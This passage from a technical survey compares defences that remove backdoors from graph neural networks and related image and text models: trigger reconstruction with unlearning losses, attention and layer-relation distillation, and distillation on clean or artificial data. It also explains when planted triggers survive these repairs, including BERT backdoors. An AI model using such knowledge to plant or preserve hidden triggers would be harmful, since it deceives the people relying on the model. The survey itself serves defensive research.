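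A defender can tune $\mu$ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the held-out reconstructed triggers stop working. If the model's predictions on ordinary graphs change a lot before that point, the trigger and the normal task probably share too many weights, or the reconstruction is poor.

### What happens without a constraint

A cruder approach is to make the model unlearn poisoned examples by raising its loss on them. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a method from image classification, does this. As Pan and Chen describe it, ABL first picks out the training examples that the model learns unusually fast, then uses gradient ascent on them to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. A defender who has only the finished model can't use ABL, because it needs the poisoned training data.

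*MADE* (2024) reports that classification accuracy fell by over 15% when unlearning covered enough of the poisoned graphs to remove the trigger's influence entirely. The paper's explanation is that a trigger usually takes up only a small part of a poisoned graph, and the model also forgets the useful structure in the rest.

### BloGBaD's penalty on poisoned features

BloGBaD comes closest to what the survey proposes. According to the abstract of *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense*, it first identifies poisoned nodes in the test graphs with a Gaussian mixture model, which sorts data into overlapping bell-shaped groups, and filters out their trigger features. It then fine-tunes the GNN with a loss that penalizes poisoned features. The survey by Yang and colleagues adds that this retraining makes the model insensitive to the trigger's characteristics.

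BloGBaD thus learns about the trigger from graphs that an attacker has submitted. This avoids searching for an unknown trigger, but the defender cannot start the repair until an attack arrives. The filter also depends on trigger nodes having features that differ from those of normal nodes, so triggers that resemble normal nodes, such as DPGBA's, would presumably be harder to catch.

Someone with access to the weights still has to apply the fine-tuning updates. The GraphProt paper, which shares three authors with the BloGBaD paper, describes BloGBaD as using "model structure details" for fine-tuning, so the defender may also need to know the model's design. So BloGBaD is a precedent for the penalty, but not evidence that queries alone are enough to fine-tune a model.

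### GCleaner's loss, term by term

Zhang and colleagues give a complete loss for GCleaner, which repairs a model after reconstructing a trigger. They first fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on clean graphs and freeze it as the teacher, $F_T$. The student $F$ starts as the original backdoored model. For each clean graph $G$, they build a second graph $G'$ by replacing its least important nodes with the reconstructed trigger, and minimise

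$$L = \big\|F(G') - F(G)\big\|_2^2 + \big\|F(G) - F_T(G)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\|H_l(G') - H_l(G)\big\|_2.$$

The first term, the $S$ of the constrained problem, compares the student's raw scores with and without the trigger, and is zero when the trigger doesn't change them. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing the student's output on $G'$ with the teacher's, but comparing it with the student's own output worked better. They think this is because the student keeps improving during the repair, while the teacher stays fixed.

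The second term serves as $C$ and keeps the student close to the teacher on clean graphs. It has no adjustable weight, so $\mu$ is effectively 1. The teacher may still contain the backdoor, since fine-tuning often fails to remove it, but this does little harm because the teacher only receives graphs without the trigger.

Suppose the student gives a clean molecule the scores (2, 0) and the same molecule with the trigger added (−1, 3), while the teacher gives the clean molecule (1.8, 0.1). The first term is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$ and the second is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$, so the early updates mostly weaken the trigger. Giving every graph the scores (0, 0) would reduce the first term to zero but raise the second to $1.8^2 + 0.1^2 = 3.25$.

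The third term compares heat maps, which estimate how much each node contributes to a class score. For layer $l$ and node $n$, GCleaner computes

$$H_l[n] = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k\, h_{n,k}\Big),$$

where $h_{n,k}$ is the $k$-th number that the layer computes for the node, and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that number, averaged over all nodes. In a backdoored model, the trigger nodes should stand out on this map. Matching the maps for $G'$ and $G$ at every layer pushes the model to give those nodes no special importance. This works node by node because the trigger replaces existing nodes, so the two graphs have the same size.

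Zhang and colleagues tested the terms separately. They don't name the dataset or attack, but the starting figures match the fixed-subgraph attack on AIDS.

| Terms in the loss | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| First term only | 9.7% | 79.1% |
| First and second | 13.0% | 92.4% |
| All three | 6.6% | 95.4% |

The first term alone disables most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by 18 points, much like the toy model when $\mu$ is too small. In AIDS, 80% of the molecules belong to one class, so the repaired model is no more accurate than one that always predicts that class. The repaired model can't be predicting it every time, because that class is also the target and the attack would then always succeed. More likely, the model has become less likely to predict the target class even when it is correct. Zhang and colleagues report that removing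 a backdoor tends to lower accuracy on the target class, and that the heat maps reduce this drop.

Adding the second term recovers most of the accuracy but raises attack success by 3 points. Adding the third term, which uses the heat maps, improves both figures, which changing $\mu$ alone probably would not do. For the other three attacks, adding the heat maps also lowers attack success by 3 to 11 points and raises accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

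### How well GCleaner works

The main experiments test four attacks on each of four graph-classification datasets. The attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs, with triggers about a fifth the size of an average graph. The defender has clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset, which is about 35 graphs for Bitcoin and 150 for COLLAB. The table gives the range over the four attacks.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After ABL | After GCleaner | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GCleaner |
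|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79–91% | 13–29% | 0–3% | 68–70% | 67–68% |
| COLLAB | 77–83% | 21–33% | 2–5% | 79–80% | 77–79% |
| AIDS | 96–99% | 20–55% | 2–7% | 95–98% | 95–96% |
| Fingerprint | 94–100% | 11–18% | 3–7% | 60–62% | 59–61% |

GCleaner cut attack success to below 7% in all sixteen cases, and no model lost more than 2.7 points of accuracy. Most repairs needed only about ten passes through the clean graphs. When the clean graphs amounted to only 1% of the data, attack success fell below 10% on all four datasets. GCleaner also worked on four GNN designs, including the GCN and GAT on which plain fine-tuning had failed on PROTEINS, although those tests used different datasets.

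The Bitcoin result is weaker evidence than it looks. About 72% of those graphs belong to the non-target class, so a model that always predicted that class would be about 72% accurate, with no successful attacks. GCleaner's repaired models are slightly less accurate than that, as were the backdoored models before repair. COLLAB and AIDS provide better evidence because the repaired models there are much more accurate than any model that always gives the same answer.

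As with the defences that retrain on poisoned data, some of the attack success rates are probably lower than a clean model's. In the GraphProt experiments, clean GCNs assigned 16.5% of GTA-triggered graphs to the target class on AIDS and 10.3% on COLLAB. After GCleaner, the rate was 2% on both. The comparison is rough because GCleaner's main tests used GINs, but a lower rate is plausible. The first term of the loss trains the model to ignore the reconstructed pattern completely, which would also remove any weakness to it that a clean model would share.

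The tests don't cover feature-only triggers. They also don't cover node classification, which Zhang and colleagues list as an open problem. Nodes in that task share a graph, so suppressing a trigger near one node could affect its neighbours.

### Replacing the clean graphs with artificial ones

GCleaner uses clean graphs to reconstruct the trigger, to fine-tune the teacher and to limit changes in the student. A defender without data would have to use artificial graphs for all three. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of unlearning using graphs synthesised from the backdoored GNN itself. Zhang and colleagues leave the data-free case to future work.

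The closest experiments on graphs use real graphs from a different dataset. With NCI1 or COLLAB graphs in place of AIDS molecules, GCleaner still reduced attack success to about 10%, with an accuracy of 88% to 93%. Always predicting the same class scores 80% on AIDS, so the worst of these models lost about half of its advantage over that baseline. GraphNAD, which relies on distillation, also lost accuracy in some cases. With graphs from NCI1 or NCI109, another set of molecules, attack success on AIDS was at most 18% and usually near zero, but accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. For some triggers, suppressing the backdoor can therefore be easier than preserving accuracy on the original task.

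On images, Chen and colleagues tested the full substitution. They kept the repair method fixed and changed only the images it used. The method searches for a small change $\delta$ that causes the most errors, then trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big).$$

Here $B$ is the set of images available to the defender. Averaged over eight attacks on the traffic-sign model, the results were:

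| Images used for the repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97% | 100% |
| Real images from the training distribution | 97% | 5% |
| Real images from another traffic-sign dataset | 63% | 32% |
| Images from direct optimisation of the pixels | 63% | 26% |
| Images from a pretrained generator | 88% | 22% |
| FRED | 93% | 7% |

Chen and colleagues' method, FRED, also uses a pretrained generator but adds two requirements for the generated images. First, small changes to an image should not alter the model's output much. Otherwise the search for $\delta$ finds one of these changes instead of the trigger, and the repair removes the wrong thing. Second, the gradient with respect to the model's weights should be small, as it is for real training images. If it is large, fine-tuning starts by moving weights that were already right, and accuracy drops. In a test on a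 single attack, the first requirement lowered attack success slightly more, and the second did more to preserve accuracy.

Both requirements would make sense for graphs, and a defender with the weights could add them to a method such as GFKD. The second is easy to compute. The first needs adapting because an edge cannot change slightly, so the defender could instead add or delete a few random edges and penalise large changes in the scores. This might also help with the problem from the previous section, where patterns that fooled the model were not the trigger.

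The generator is a harder problem. FRED's was trained on a separate set of clean images, so it could produce realistic images from the start. GFKD and DFAD-GNN have no such data and learn what a graph should look like only from the model. In that respect they are closer to direct pixel optimisation, which did badly. Where public graphs from the same field exist, a generator trained on them might be a better substitute.

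The generator also affects whether triggers end up in the artificial data. Chen and colleagues warn that if images of the target class contain the trigger, training on them with the target label strengthens the backdoor. GCleaner's second term would have the same effect on graphs. If an artificial graph contains the trigger, the teacher assigns it to the target class with high confidence, and the second term trains the student to preserve that prediction.

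A classifier trained to recognise the triggers found none in FRED's images. Even when half of the generator's training images carried a trigger, only 2% of its output did. Chen and colleagues argue that a generator trained on clean images cannot produce a trigger, however hard the search pushes towards the target class. A graph search that can place any edge is not restricted in this way. The defender could leave out artificial graphs of the target class, but then the constraint would not protect accuracy on that class, which is most at risk, so a few real examples of it would be especially valuable.

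A very small real sample can make a large difference. With one real image per class, one attack on the traffic-sign model still succeeded every time after the repair. Adding 20 FRED images per class cut attack success to zero and raised accuracy to 98%, about as good as with 20 real images per class. On two other datasets, the mixed set also did at least as well as 20 real images.

### What a defender with only queries can use

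A black-box defender has to apply the loss to a copy of the model, for the reasons given earlier. Most of GCleaner's loss carries over without difficulty. The first and third terms involve only the student, which the defender owns. The second needs the original model's output on each ordinary graph, and one query per graph supplies it if the service returns soft labels. The logarithms of the class probabilities equal the raw scores minus a constant that is the same for every class:

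$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Subtracting the average over the classes from each model's scores removes the constant, so the defender can compare the scores directly. With hard labels, the defender would have to use an ordinary classification loss, which is a looser constraint because hard labels do not show how confident the original model was.

GCleaner's heat maps could make the copy less sensitive to the trigger, but they can't recover knowledge lost in copying. If the copy agrees with the original on only 80% of ordinary graphs, the second term has to improve that agreement while the first removes the backdoor, and both depend on the same artificial graphs. If the copy never learned to respond to the trigger, $F(G')$ and $F(G)$ are already close, so the first term has little effect and the defender can skip the unlearning.

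## Why might a distilled model lose the trigger?

If no input in the transfer set contains the trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it. Whether the student ends up with the backdoor then depends mostly on its initial weights.

### A toy model

Suppose a model scores Twitter accounts and calls an account "genuine" when the score is positive. The backdoored teacher computes

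$$T(G) = c(G) + 10\,t(G),$$

where $c(G)$ is the score from ordinary evidence, and $t(G)$ is 1 if the graph contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The student has the same form, with its own clean score $\hat{c}(G)$ and an adjustable weight $b$ in place of the 10:

$$S(G) = \hat{c}(G) + b\,t(G).$$

Distillation minimises the average squared difference between $S$ and $T$ over $N$ transfer graphs. The gradient for $b$ is

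$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{G}\big(S(G) - T(G)\big)\,t(G).$$

If no transfer graph contains the trigger, every $t(G)$ is 0, so the gradient for $b$ is also 0 and $b$ keeps its starting value. That value is near 0 in a fresh student with small random weights, and 10 in a student copied from the teacher. If a fake account has a clean score of −3, adding the trigger leaves its score at about −3 ("fake") in the fresh student but raises it to 7 ("genuine") in the copied one. Both students can match the teacher perfectly on ordinary graphs, so testing on those graphs can't reveal this difference.

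The copied student agrees with the teacher on every input from the start, so the loss is already zero and the student doesn't change. Many training procedures also shrink every weight a little at each step (weight decay), but this is far too slow to help. With the settings used in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), an image defence, weight decay alone would take $b$ from 10 to about 9.9 over the whole repair.

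A student that starts as a copy of its teacher can keep the backdoor, as an experiment on text shows. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, planted six different backdoors in BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They distilled each poisoned model into a copy of itself. Distillation lowered the average attack success rate from 96% to 93%. Only one attack weakened noticeably, from 85% to 70%.

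The toy model is too simple, because a real network has no separate weight for the trigger. If ordinary graphs partly resemble the trigger, they give $b$ a gradient, and even a fresh student can learn the backdoor from them. But the toy model does suggest that a defender can start the student from different weights, compare something other than the two models' outputs, or add inputs that contain the trigger.

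### Comparing internal layers

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the backdoored model as the student. The defender fine-tunes a copy of it on a small set of clean, labelled images and freezes that copy as the teacher. The student then trains on the same images with the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for differences between the two models' attention maps. An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, measured by summing the squares of the layer's values at that position.

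Two models can give the same answer and still have different attention maps, so penalizing differences between the maps can change weights that matching outputs alone would leave untouched. With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced average attack success over six attacks from 99% to 7%, and accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37%. That fine-tuned model is NAD's teacher, so the student was far less responsive to the trigger than its teacher.

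It isn't obvious why. The penalty, which adds up squared activations, can only affect neurons that clean images activate at least weakly, because the derivative of $F^2$ is $2F$, which is zero for a neuron whose output $F$ is zero. Li and colleagues argue that adding up the squares gives backdoor neurons a gradient even when clean images don't activate them, which can't be right if taken literally. When clean images do activate these neurons, the penalty works because the fine-tuned teacher's neurons already respond a little differently.

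Training the student for too long can also make it overfit to its partly repaired teacher. This began to happen when the researchers ran NAD for 20 epochs (passes through the clean images), so they recommend stopping once validation accuracy levels off, which took about five epochs. The choice of teacher matters too. Pairing an unrepaired teacher with a fine-tuned student barely lowered attack success. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean images worked well against the backdoors, but it wasn't very accurate and lowered the student's accuracy.

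*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the comparison to relations between layers. The method works on image models, and its graph describes the model's own layers. Each node is one layer's attention map, and each edge is the distance between two maps. The student has to match the teacher's nodes and edges, and a third loss lets each student layer learn from several teacher layers, using learned weights. The losses therefore capture more differences between the backdoored student and the teacher, and so provide more gradients to update the student. Average attack success fell to 2.4%, compared with 5.7% for NAD in the same experiments.

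Later papers make it less clear how much the attention maps contribute. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) and *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) also compared NAD with plain fine-tuning. All four papers tested mainly or only on CIFAR-10, with about 5% clean data and six attacks. The table shows average attack success.

| Measured by | Before repair | Fine-tuning | NAD |
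|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 99% | 37% | 7% |
| Pang and colleagues | 97% | 21% | 11% |
| Huo and Wolter | 94% | 13% | 12% |
| Xia and colleagues | 88% | 6% | 6% |

NAD beat fine-tuning by 30 points in the paper that introduced it, by 10 in another, and by about one point in the remaining two. The papers use different network designs and partly different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the advantage depends on the set-up. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from a much larger benchmark in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They tested sixteen mitigation methods in 122,236 experiments and found that most of the newer ones were not substantially better than two early ones.

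### Randomising part of the student

Pang and colleagues compare only the outputs of the teacher and the student. To create the student, they copy the teacher and replace a random share of the weights in each layer with random values. The share rises from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last blocks, and about a fifth of all the weights are replaced. The damaged copy no longer agrees with the teacher on ordinary images, so the loss is above zero and training starts to change the weights. None of the training images contains the trigger, so training restores the normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

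Distillation needs no labels. With 2,500 unlabelled images, it cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 97% to 0.5%.

The location of the random weights mainly affected accuracy. Accuracy after distillation was 86% when most of them were in the early layers and almost 92% when most were in the later layers. Early layers pick out basic features that the later layers depend on, and a few thousand images may not be enough to relearn them. A student with entirely random weights would have to learn all of these features from scratch.

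Two further tests are relevant to a defender who has only queries or artificial data. First, hard labels worked nearly as well as soft labels. Attack success was 2.8% with hard labels and 3.7% with soft ones, while accuracy was about one point lower. Second, the images didn't have to come from the original task:

| Images used to repair the CIFAR-10 models | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
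| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 91.6% |
| Photographs of many other subjects | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| A more varied set of photographs | 9.7% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 82.6% |

These averages include some failures. An attack that slightly warps the image still succeeded 84% of the time with traffic signs, and one that blends in random noise succeeded 62% of the time with the first set of photographs. When Pang and colleagues kept the number of images at 2,000 but drew them from more classes, attack success tended to fall. If graphs behave similarly, varied artificial graphs should help remove the backdoor as well as keep the student accurate.

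### GraphNAD's attention maps

GraphNAD, from *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, applies attention distillation to graphs. It follows NAD's procedure, fine-tuning the teacher for 10 epochs and then distilling it into the backdoored student for 30 epochs, using the same clean graphs for both.

An image's attention map has one value per position. GraphNAD's has one value per node. For node $v$ in layer $l$ it is

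$$A^l_v = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}} \sum_i \big|F^l_{i,v}\big|^p,$$

where $F^l_{i,v}$ is the $i$-th number that the layer computes for the node, $d_v$ is the node's number of links, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of links in the graph. The method sets $p$ to 2 by default. It then divides the map by its length, so that only the pattern counts and not its overall strength. The loss for the layer is the distance between the student's map and the teacher's:

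$$L_{AD}^l = \left\| \frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|_2} - \frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|_2} \right\|_2.$$

Take the chain A–B–C again. B has two links and the others have one, so the degree weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Suppose the student's sums of squares for the three nodes are 1, 2 and 9, and the teacher's are 1, 2 and 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, after degree weighting | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Student, normalised | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
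| Teacher, after degree weighting | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Teacher, normalised | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The distance between the normalised maps is 0.87. The student can reduce it by responding less to C, even if both models already put the graph in the same class.

The degree weighting makes well-connected nodes count for more. This should work better for dense triggers than for sparse ones, but the reported tests vary only $p$, not the weighting. All values of $p$ from 1 to 4 worked, and 2 was usually best. Larger values concentrate the map on a few nodes, and on Fingerprint, a dataset of fingerprints turned into small graphs, $p = 4$ left attack success as high as 8.7%.

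### GraphNAD's relations between layers

The second loss compares how the numbers change from one layer to another. For layers $i$ and $j$, GraphNAD computes

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|_2}$$

for both models. It uses the layers' full outputs here, because a small clean set yields little information and an attention map would throw some of it away.

GraphNAD compares the student's $R^{ij}$ with the teacher's using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections of points are. This method projects the points onto a line, turning each into a single number, then sorts each model's numbers and compares the two lists position by position. For example, the lists (2, 0) and (1, 3) become (0, 2) and (1, 3), which are 1 apart at both positions, so the distance is 1. The method repeats this for different lines and combines the results. A three-layer GNN has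 three pairs of layers, and GraphNAD adds up the distances for all three.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta \sum_l L_{AD}^l + \gamma \sum_{i<j} \widetilde{W}_2\big(R_T^{ij}, R_S^{ij}\big),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss against the true labels, $\widetilde{W}_2$ is the sliced distance, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 by default. The classification loss is there because matching the maps doesn't by itself guarantee correct predictions.

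The paper tests what each part contributes. It doesn't name the dataset, but the last row matches the results for AIDS.

| Terms in the loss | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 38.7% | 91.2% |
| With layer relations | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| With attention maps | 3.6% | 89.7% |
| With both | 0.6% | 97.5% |

The table doesn't really support the paper's account, in which the attention maps remove the backdoor and the layer relations protect accuracy. On its own, the layer-relation loss removed most of what was left of the backdoor and slightly lowered accuracy. The attention loss alone also lowered accuracy slightly, but the two together raised it by more than 6 points, and it is unclear why.

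### How well GraphNAD works

The main tests cover three attacks (the fixed subgraph, GTA and Motif-BA) on four datasets, with a GIN as the model. The defender has labelled clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset, or about 33 graphs for PROTEINS. The table gives the range over the three attacks.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
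| PROTEINS | 43–96% | 1.5% | 68–73% | 69–73% |
| COLLAB | 77–92% | 0.5–0.7% | 80% | 74–78% |
| AIDS | 78–100% | 0.6% | 98–99% | 97–99% |
| Fingerprint | 92–100% | 0.8–3.5% | 60–62% | 59–60% |

Attack success was below 5% in all twelve cases, and the largest loss of accuracy was just under 6 points, on COLLAB. By comparison, plain distillation with 5% clean data left GTA's success rate on PROTEINS at 41% for the same type of model. With only 1% clean data, GraphNAD kept attack success below 10% on all four datasets. Attack success also stayed below 7% on four GNN designs.

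The PROTEINS result can't come from a model that always gives the same answer, since such a model would be about 60% accurate. But the attack success rate is suspiciously low, since GTA succeeded 17% to 21% of the time on clean models of other designs. Unlike GCleaner, GraphNAD never uses a trigger, so nothing in its loss should make the model more resistant than a clean one.

The repaired model may have become less likely to predict the target class in general, and *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* reports somewhat lower accuracy on that class. GTA also tailors its triggers to the backdoored model, so they may work less well once that model's weights change. The test set has only about 220 graphs, so a 1.5% success rate means at most three successful attacks. Testing a clean GIN with the same triggers would help settle the question.

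The paper also tests an attacker who knows about GraphNAD and trains GTA's triggers so that the backdoored model's attention maps resemble a clean model's. GraphNAD still reduced attack success to between 0% and 8%, but accuracy fell more than it did with the ordinary attack, from 76% to 66% on PROTEINS and from 78% to 66% on COLLAB.

GraphNAD was designed for three-layer GNNs and may do worse on those with fewer layers, which have fewer maps and relations to match. Its tests cover only graph classification.

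### Using graphs from another dataset

When the researchers repaired AIDS models with NCI1 or NCI109 graphs, the outcome depended heavily on the attack. They had to add a constant feature of 0 to every NCI1 node to make the graphs fit the model's input.

| Graphs used for the repair | Attack | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | Fixed subgraph | 18.0% | 95.6% |
| NCI1 | GTA | 0.5% | 90.9% |
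| NCI1 | Motif-BA | 0.5% | 82.1% |
| NCI109 | Fixed subgraph | 8.2% | 88.8% |
| NCI109 | GTA | 0.0% | 81.8% |
| NCI109 | Motif-BA | 1.0% | 81.2% |

With real AIDS graphs, accuracy was between 97% and 99%. Three of the six repaired models were barely more accurate than always choosing the larger class, which scores 80%. The only model that stayed close to its original accuracy also kept more of its backdoor than any of the others.

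Labels may be part of the problem. GraphNAD's classification loss needs a correct class for every graph, and the classes in NCI1 and NCI109 describe a different property from those in AIDS. If GraphNAD used those labels, it partly trained the model for the wrong task. A defender could replace them with the suspect model's soft labels, which would at least refer to the right classes. Pang and colleagues did this for images and kept almost all the accuracy when the substitute photographs were varied enough. Nobody appears to have tried it with GraphNAD.

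### Training on inputs that contain the trigger

In the toy model, $b$ does get a gradient once some inputs contain the trigger, but ordinary distillation then pulls it towards 10, so the defender has to reverse or weaken that pull.

In BeDKD, the defender has the poisoned model's weights, the poisoned training set and a small number of clean examples, but doesn't know which training examples are poisoned. To find some of them, the defender copies the model and trains the copy on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. This destroys the copy's normal behaviour but leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the training examples on which the copy and the original still agree are probably poisoned.

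The repair alternates between two steps. On clean examples, the student learns to match the correct labels and the poisoned teacher's outputs. On suspected poisoned examples, the same loss is negated, which pushes the student away from the teacher's outputs and the attacker's label. The negated loss has no minimum and would eventually ruin the model if the steps on clean examples didn't counteract it. GCleaner's first term is safer in this respect because it reaches its minimum when the trigger has no effect.

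Wu and colleagues used 320 clean examples per class and 32 poisoned ones to reduce average attack success from about 98% to 1.3% across three text datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a dataset of offensive posts, they also replaced the clean examples with text written by GPT-4o. Attack success fell to 1.5%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. Artificial data can therefore work well for this kind of distillation, at least when a capable outside model writes it. The graph generators described earlier don't use such a model.

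Huo and Wolter instead weaken the pull toward the attacker's label. Their defender trains image models on poisoned data and also has a small clean set. They found that when a backdoored model misclassifies a triggered image of a dog as a truck, "dog" often has the second-highest probability. So they train a first model normally, then train a second one on the first model's soft labels, leaving out each image's labelled class. If the soft label is 0.90 for truck, 0.07 for dog, 0.02 for deer and 0.01 for cat, leaving out "truck" and rescaling gives 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for cat, so the second model learns to give "dog" the highest probability.

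This reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 only from 94% to 78%, so a student that trains on triggered inputs can keep most of the backdoor even if it is never given the target class as a label. Next, the two models train together on clean images. The second copies the first model's outputs, and the first copies the second model's internal layers. With clean images equal to 5% of the training set, attack success fell to 3.3% and accuracy fell from 91% to 88%.

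Someone who has only downloaded a GNN lacks the poisoned training set that both methods use. They could replace BeDKD's poisoned examples by inserting a reconstructed trigger into clean or artificial graphs, but the repair would then depend on how closely the reconstruction matched the real trigger.

### What works with outputs alone

Most of these methods need the suspect model's weights, either to read its internal layers or to give the student its starting point:

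| Method | Tested on | Student starts as | What the student matches | Could it work through queries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Images | The backdoored model | Internal layers | No |
| Attention relation graphs | Images | The backdoored model | Internal layers | No |
| GraphNAD | Graphs | The backdoored model | Internal layers | No |
| Cleansing with unlabelled data | Images | A partly randomised copy | Outputs | Only with a fresh student |
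| BeDKD | Text | The backdoored model | Outputs and the last hidden layer | No |
| NT-ML | Images | A model the defender trained | Outputs | No, the defender trains both models |
| Several outsourced models | Images | A fresh model | Outputs | Yes, with soft labels |

*Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025), listed in the last row, considers a customer who orders the same image classifier from seven providers, all of whom plant backdoors with the same target class. The customer averages the seven models' raw scores and trains a new model to match the average, using a small set of clean, labelled images. The customer then distils that model into a smaller one.

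The paper assumes full access to the seven models, but the method uses only their scores. Soft labels would be enough, because their logarithms can replace the raw scores, as in the black-box version of GCleaner's loss.

Averaging the teachers' outputs weakens the triggers before the student learns anything. If only one teacher in seven responds to a trigger, its extra 10 points become about 1.4 in the average. Training a fresh student weakens the triggers further. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, combining the seven models' predictions directly left attack success at 17%, while the fresh student's rate was 0.1%. The toy model predicts this drop because the student trained only on clean images. The student's accuracy was 98.9%, close to a clean model's 99.4%.

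CIFAR-10 was harder:

| | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2.9% | 85.3% |
| Majority vote of the seven models | 5.1% | 83.1% |
| First student | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| Second, smaller student | 5.4% | 66.8% |

The attack succeeds about as often on the first student as on a clean model, which is as good as removal can get. But the first student lost almost 17 points of accuracy, and a simple majority vote did nearly as well against the triggers with hardly any loss of accuracy. The second student was worse on both measures, so the extra round of distillation seems useful only for making the model smaller.

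It is also unclear how much the CIFAR-10 students learned from their teachers. Heydari and colleagues used 4,000 clean labelled images. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on 2,500 such images, with no teacher, and reached 61% to 65% accuracy. The networks differ, but most of the students' 67% to 69% accuracy may come from the labels. If so, their low attack success would be weak evidence that distillation removes backdoors, because a model trained only on clean labels would not have one.

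A defender with some labelled graphs should therefore also train a model on them without the teacher. If the distilled student isn't clearly more accurate, the defender can use that model instead and avoid the risk of inheriting the trigger.

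## When does the trigger survive distillation?

The case for distillation assumes that no input in the transfer set contains the trigger. A defender without the original data can't easily guarantee this, because the transfer graphs come from the suspect model or from third parties. Experiments on images also show that a student can inherit a backdoor from inputs that don't contain the trigger.

### Clean images against artificial ones

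Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and distilled each into smaller student networks. The teachers assigned 94% to 100% of triggered images to the target class. Some students trained on 10,000 clean photographs from the original dataset, and others on images from ZSKT, a data-free method. Its generator is trained to produce images on which teacher and student disagree. The table shows how often the triggers worked on the students. The last column gives the rates with ABD, a defence described below.

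| Trigger | Clean photographs | Artificial images | Artificial images with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 4.3% | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Small Trojan square | 1.7% | 96.8% | 33.3% |
| Trojan watermark | 11.1% | 93.9% | 22.5% |
| Blended image | 4.3% | 74.4% | 23.1% |
| Large Trojan square | 17.8% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| Square in a corner | 9.1% | 37.8% | 1.9% |
| Clean-label attack | 2.1% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
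| Invisible, few pixels | 3.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Invisible, whole image | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Wave across the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With clean photographs, no trigger worked more than 18% of the time. With artificial images, three worked more than 90% of the time, and the average over all ten was 48%. The students in the two groups were about equally accurate (76% and 78% on average), so poor copying alone doesn't explain the low rates with clean photographs.

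Triggers that cover a small area mostly survived better than those spread thinly over the whole image, though the Trojan watermark and the blended image were exceptions. The network design also mattered, as the grid's success rate in the student fell from 97% to 5% when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16. On traffic signs, by contrast, every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tested reached the student. They suspect this is because the signs in each class look so alike.

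They also tried two other data-free methods, CMI, which generates more realistic images, and one that cuts patches out of a single large photograph. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten triggers worked on the student more than 90% of the time.

### Why artificial inputs carry the backdoor

ZSKT's generator has a reason to produce triggers. Suppose a fresh student $S$ ignores the trigger $\delta$, so that $S(x+\delta) = S(x)$. If the student already matches the teacher $T$ fairly well on the clean image $x$, adding the trigger increases the disagreement $D$ between them:

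$$D\big(T(x+\delta),\, S(x+\delta)\big) = D\big(T(x+\delta),\, S(x)\big) > D\big(T(x),\, S(x)\big).$$

The generator maximises $D$, so it tends to move towards graphs that contain the trigger or something like it. The student then trains on the teacher's responses to those graphs. In the toy model from the previous section, the teacher and student differ by 10 points on a graph with the trigger, but without the trigger they differ only by the gap between their clean scores.

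Zhuang and colleagues trained a graph generator, DFAD-GNN, against the student to maximise the same kind of disagreement. With a backdoored teacher, it would probably find dense triggers easily, because it links nodes with similar features, so a group of nodes with nearly identical features becomes a dense subgraph. The version of StealGNN that looks for disagreement between two copies of the model seems safer, because neither copy starts with the backdoor and the trigger therefore gives the generator no special advantage. Both points are inferred from how the methods work, not from tests on backdoored GNNs.

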